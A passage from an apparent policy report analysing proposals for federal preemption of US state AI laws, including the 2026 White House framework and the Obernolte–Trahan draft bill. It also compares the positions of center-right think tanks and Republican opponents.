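The December order also told White House officials to draft recommendations for a law. On March 20, 2026, they released a National Policy Framework, which CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes as a series of proposals for Congress. The framework has no legal force. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quotes the White House's request in the framework that Congress preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens". Under the proposals, states could still enforce laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, and control zoning.

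The effect of preemption would depend largely on how Congress worded the clause. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a broad ban on regulating "AI development" could make Colorado's AI act and California's rules on automated decisions unenforceable. AAF has no known comment on the framework.

AAF has analyzed the next bill, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. The bill would bar states for three years from regulating the development of frontier models, including how companies train and evaluate them and the conditions under which they release them. States would keep their consumer-protection laws, generally applicable laws and authority over how people use AI. If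 enacted, the bill's express preemption clause would bind the states, and because the bill also regulates companies, it avoids the doubt about the moratorium.

The draft's duties for frontier developers resemble California's. A developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on its testing and notify regulators of serious safety incidents. Licensed private auditors would check whether the developer followed its plan and whether its precautions were adequate. According to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *US Federal*, the draft also protects whistleblowers and provides for civil penalties. Developers would not need government approval before releasing a model.

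The draft would affect existing state laws unevenly. It would probably displace most of what California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require, because they regulate frontier developers directly. Much of Colorado's act would probably survive, because it concerns decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Yet AAF had said that AI laws in two states, Colorado and California, could raise companies' compliance costs. Because the California and New York frontier laws already resemble each other, the draft would impose uniformity where state laws differ least.

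In its article, AAF calls the draft Congress's "most significant attempt" at governing frontier AI but does not urge Congress to pass it. AAF comes closest to approving the draft when it calls treating development and deployment separately "intuitive and logical", since development raises national security concerns and suits a uniform federal framework, while deployment often causes the consumer harms that states have traditionally handled. But AAF doubts that the two can be kept separate, because companies keep changing a model after release and build most consumer tools on top of frontier models. If a company adapts such a model to screen job applicants, a state rule on testing the adapted model for bias might count as regulating either development or deployment.

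The article also raises the question of whether transparency and audits are enough when risks are hard to foresee. Luna's earlier article on the Action Plan did not discuss catastrophic risk.

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, while a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23, the draft's sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI that the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents as part of the same framework. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and no federal statute broadly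 overrode state AI laws.

### Is Congress the only route?

Luna's claim that only Congress can establish a durable national framework fits what happened after the summer of 2025. The Action Plan and the order left state laws in force, and legislatures kept passing more. A new president can also revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's main AI order when he returned to office in January 2025.

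The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business dealings, is a good counterexample to Luna's claim. It is state law, published by its drafters in the early 1950s, and nearly every state had adopted it by the late 1960s without an order from Congress. States could in principle do the same for AI, and New York's move toward California's frontier law is a small step in that direction. But the process is slow and no state has to take part, so Luna's claim is right if a national framework must bind states that don't want it.

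Even then, a statute might not last. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would let states regulate frontier development again after three years unless Congress renewed the ban. Renewal is quite possible. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year moratorium on new state taxes on internet access, extended it repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2016. But companies could not count on Congress doing the same for AI, and neither could states deciding whether to keep staff who know how to regulate it.

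### The gap that preemption can leave

The most common objection to the moratorium was that it would have removed state rules and replaced them, in LawAI's words, "with nothing". The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, made the same complaint days before the Senate vote. Forty state attorneys general called it "irresponsible" to block the states while Congress failed to act, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*. Luna's article on the Action Plan attributes this objection to critics and does not say whether it is correct.

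The moratorium would have left only a partial gap, because generally applicable laws would have stayed in force, but states would have lost their power to require precautions before any harm occurs. Congress sometimes leaves such gaps on purpose. It left air fares to the market, for example, but kept federal safety rules for aircraft. The moratorium's supporters could have argued that AI likewise needs no special rules, but the benefits of uniformity do not support that claim, which is about AI's risks.

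The objection has since influenced supporters of preemption. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus after the moratorium's defeat that there should be "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework". Luna's call for safeguards is consistent with this view, although Luna never makes them a condition of preemption.

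The Obernolte–Trahan draft largely meets the objection. AAF's article notes that the draft gives little attention to children's safety, privacy and intellectual property, but states could still legislate on how people use AI, so they could act on these issues even if the federal government did not. A gap could still open at the start if the ban on state rules took effect before the government had licensed any auditors. If transparency and audits proved too weak, no state could impose stricter conditions on releasing a frontier model until the three years were over.

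## How AAF compares with other center-right groups

Most center-right technology groups agree with AAF's analysts that Congress should write national rules for AI, but several want Congress to block state AI laws while it works out the federal rules. Luna would first identify where safeguards are most needed. Other conservatives, including many Republican officeholders, oppose giving up state laws unless Congress offers comparable protection.

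### Whether to pause state laws, and for how long

The R Street Institute has campaigned hardest for a pause. In April 2025, Thierer proposed one to a House working group in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). States would hold off on AI-specific rules while lawmakers learned which harms actually appeared. He testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that American developers were caught between a "Brussels Effect" of overzealous European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local ones.

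Thierer has not insisted on a particular length for the moratorium. When senators cut the House's ten years to five, he wrote that the compromise offered a path forward. In September, after the Senate had removed the moratorium, Thierer (2025) told a House judiciary subcommittee that Congress could either try again or preempt specific kinds of state law.

The International Center for Law & Economics calls a pause "regulatory forbearance" and also doesn't say how long it should last. It cites as precedent a 2004 law that restricted new safety rules for commercial spaceflight companies such as SpaceX during a "learning period". The comparison is weaker than it looks because that law restrained a federal agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the states. The law also concerned the safety of people aboard, who had to accept the risk in writing, whereas job applicants rejected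 by an algorithm have not agreed to any risk. The agency still licensed launches during the pause to protect people on the ground. The pause was supposed to last eight years, but Congress kept extending it and in 2024 moved the end date to 2028.

The center offers more evidence on cost than AAF does, though its main figures don't concern AI. One is a projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation that the lack of a uniform federal privacy law costs the economy $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Unlike Luna's 17 percent figure, this is at least an attempt to price duplication, but it assumed that all 50 states would pass privacy laws, and only 20 had passed comprehensive ones by 2024. Another, that regulation acts like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and cuts innovation by 5.4 percent, comes from a study of French labor rules for firms with at least 50 employees.

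The broadest appeal for a pause was Americans for Prosperity's letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Its 43 signatories include Thierer, several technology trade associations and 11 state or regional think tanks. The number slightly overstates the breadth of support, since Concerned Veterans for America and the LIBRE Initiative belong to the same Koch-founded network as Americans for Prosperity. The signers want Congress to preempt "certain" AI-specific laws temporarily, but they don't list the laws or say how long the ban should last. That vagueness may have helped assemble the coalition. Grover Norquist's group, Americans for Tax Reform, had endorsed a ten-year ban the previous summer, and Norquist could sign this letter alongside people who would accept much less.

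AAF did not sign, but neither did the Cato Institute or the International Center for Law & Economics, so a missing signature is poor evidence of opposition. AAF's stated policy of taking no positions as an organization would be enough to explain why it did not sign. But Luna has not called for a pause elsewhere either.

The signers argue that a pause gives Congress time to write a balanced framework, but it could also remove the pressure to write one. Companies that dislike state laws would already have what they wanted most, so some would have little reason to lobby for federal duties. Unlike a pause of unspecified length, a short one with a firm end date reduces this problem, because companies would know that state rules could return.

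### What should replace the state laws

Thierer's September testimony describes what a national framework should contain in much more detail than Luna's article does. He wants Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models and give responsibility for the models' safety to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argues that such rules affect the whole country and that state officials lack the necessary expertise and access to classified intelligence. He is open to new federal transparency requirements or liability rules.

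On algorithmic discrimination, Thierer would stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments in advance, but let them punish discrimination afterwards under general laws. This would remove central duties in Colorado's 2024 act. States would keep control of AI in policing, schools and elections. Luna's framework could be stricter, because Luna mentions hiring and lending as areas federal rules might cover.

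Thierer's plan would leave the regulation of AI development mostly to Congress and the regulation of AI use mostly to the states. The 2026 House draft divides the work in a similar way, and AAF doubts that anyone can separate development from use in practice. That objection applies equally to Thierer's plan and identifies a real weakness in an idea that AAF's allies depend on.

Thierer also proposes a standing working group, under NIST, to develop common definitions for matters that Congress leaves to the states, such as child safety. State bills define terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision" differently, and some differ on what counts as "artificial intelligence". With common definitions, a company would still face several laws but would spend less on finding out which ones cover its product. Luna does not discuss this option, though it would fit AAF's complaint about confusion.

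The International Center for Law & Economics is content to rely on existing law during a pause, including negligence, product liability and fraud law. It accepts that existential risks are a matter for Congress. In its later commentary, it discusses the replacement more. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) approves of the White House's attempt to set a national baseline but finds "important gaps" in it.

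The Cato Institute is harder to classify. In a paper for Cato, Levine asks states to restrain themselves but does not ask Congress to stop them. In discussing the White House's proposals, Cato emphasizes that the administration's national approach still lets states enforce generally applicable laws.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that studies marriage and children, disputes that state AI laws form a harmful patchwork. Yet Hayden accepts that a well-tailored federal law could be useful, and favors one that sets minimum protections for children and consumers and lets states add stronger ones.

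| | Pause state laws first? | For how long? | What should replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, American Action Forum | Takes no position | No length given | Light-touch rules with targeted safeguards |
| Thierer, R Street | Yes, or preempt specific laws | Flexible; welcomed five years | Federal oversight of frontier models; general laws for most harms |
| International Center for Law & Economics | Yes | No length given | Existing law, then a national framework |
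| Levine, for Cato | Asks states to hold back voluntarily | No length given | Existing law and regulatory sandboxes |
| Americans for Prosperity and co-signers | Yes, for "certain" laws | "Temporarily" | A national framework that Congress has yet to write |
| Hayden, Institute for Family Studies | Sees no urgent need | No length given | A federal standard that states may exceed for children and consumers |

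Luna asks for safeguards, but Thierer also allows for some new federal duties, so that request alone does not set AAF apart. The two differ more clearly in order and tone. Luna presents the cases for and against state regulation and wants Congress to work out the safeguards as part of the framework, while Thierer treats state laws as an urgent threat.

No known article by Westling argues for or against overriding state AI laws, so this comparison relies mainly on Luna's articles.

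### Whether the president can act alone

AAF is closer to its allies on this question. In late 2025 the R Street Institute urged Congress to deal with state AI laws through the annual defense bill, and warned that inaction would bring more state regulation in 2026. Congress did not act, and President Trump signed the December order instead. R Street's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* presents the order sympathetically as a response to overreaching states, but Thierer's constitutional argument is about the power of Congress. The January letter likewise praises the president while asking Congress to legislate.

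The main disagreement is over conditions on federal funding. The Foundation for American Innovation called the Action Plan's funding condition a "reasonable incentive", arguing that the government may try to get the most from its own AI spending. Luna warned that a court could find such a condition coercive.

Events have so far supported those who wanted legislation. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported no indication that the White House had sued a state over its AI law or withheld money. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and Republicans were among the sponsors.

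### The Republican opposition

Federalism was the first objection. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the House budget bill in May 2025 and afterwards said she had not known it contained the moratorium. She called the provision a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill, since it passed by a single vote. Votes on so large a bill are otherwise a poor guide to opinions about AI. Representatives Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Chip Roy of Texas usually resist expansions of federal power, so both had reason to share Greene's objection, but Massie voted against the bill mainly because of the deficit and Roy voted for it.

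Republican opposition to the moratorium extended beyond a few House members. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* counts 17 Republican governors among its critics. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has gone further and campaigned for state rules. The Blaze's *AI faces death by a thousand state regulations*, which favors preemption, quotes his description of AI as "very dangerous". He has also called a ban on state AI laws a subsidy to Big Tech. In December 2025 he pointed out that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, though Congress could, a point on which he and Luna agree.

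Child safety was an equally important reason. Senator Blackburn, whose withdrawal of support helped defeat the moratorium, argued that it would let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). Her state, Tennessee, had a particular interest in creators as the home of the country music industry, and in 2024 it extended its protection of a person's name and likeness to the voice. Hayden reports that states have also begun to regulate chatbots and Texas bars AI systems from encouraging self-harm.

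Blackburn does not oppose all preemption. Hayden praises Blackburn's AI bill because it would create federal rules while leaving states free to protect children and consumers more strongly. Later federal proposals partly meet this condition on preemption. The December order told officials not to recommend that Congress preempt child-safety laws, and the 2026 House draft would let states regulate how people use AI.

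The opponents also distrust the companies that would benefit. Hayden says that Big Tech's lobbyists have sought the broadest possible preemption and that earlier proposals would very likely have overridden state regulation of social media. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a similar argument for Fox News in June 2025. The moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI, and that term could include the software a social network uses to choose what to show a child. Cochrane feared for laws on online safety, privacy and censorship in Texas, Florida and Utah.

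Supporters of preemption answer the federalism objection by saying that interstate commerce is a federal matter. Thierer points out that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce to keep states from erecting trade barriers against one another. California's rules in practice reach people in other states, who have no vote on them but do elect members of Congress. The Reason Foundation similarly argues that a ban on state rules for the design and performance of AI models fits the basic principles of federalism.

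This is a good answer to the claim that preemption violates states' rights, and DeSantis concedes that Congress has the power to preempt state laws, but that doesn't settle whether it should. The case for preemption is strongest for rules on how a company trains a frontier model, since the company cannot easily train a different one for each state. It is weaker for a rule that a chatbot must tell users in Maine that it is not a person, because a company may be able to comply there without changing its product elsewhere.

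Some replies dealt with the opponents' motives instead. The James Madison Institute accused the state legislators and attorneys general who opposed preemption of "protecting turf". Members of Congress also tend to defend their own powers, and this motive does not show that a state law on chatbots is bad.

Thierer's more useful reply was to quote Democrats who shared his worry. Governors Jared Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York had all complained about differing state rules. But a governor can prefer one national standard and still regulate while Congress has not set one, and Hochul signed New York's frontier-model law three months after Thierer testified.

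Luna's article on the Action Plan barely addresses this opposition. It discusses federalism mainly as a way to test policies, whereas Greene claims that the decision belongs to the states. It does not discuss children or distrust of large technology companies. AAF's balanced presentation therefore omits some of the objections that mattered most to the Republicans whose votes a federal law would need.

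### AAF's influence

AAF played a minor role in this debate. None of the 53 footnotes in Thierer's September testimony cites AAF, though they do cite Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics. One witness's footnotes are a narrow sample, and about a third of these refer to Thierer's own work. Still, AAF drew on R Street more visibly than R Street drew on AAF. AAF summarized R Street's call for a national framework in its review of comments on the planned Action Plan. No congressional hearing or government report on state AI laws is known to have relied on AAF's analysis.

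AAF's former staff are more prominent in the debate than its publications. Levine was a technology analyst there before joining the Foundation for American Innovation. Juan Londoño, another former AAF analyst, became chief regulatory analyst at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. He helped write the alliance's advice on the Action Plan, *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance* (Williams, Savickas and colleagues). The alliance's president later signed the January letter. Jennifer Huddleston, a former director of AAF's technology program, now works on technology policy at Cato.

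Will Rinehart, who held the same AAF post before Huddleston, is now at the American Enterprise Institute. In his footnotes, Thierer cites three of Rinehart's articles, two of them on the cost of AI legislation, but all three date from 2025, years after Rinehart left AAF.

AAF has employed people who later joined the debate, but this is weaker evidence that its arguments persuaded anyone than a citation would be. Huddleston and Rinehart left long before Congress considered a moratorium. Westling joined the International Center for Law & Economics about six months after Stout made the case for forbearance in May 2025, so the move does not explain that group's position.
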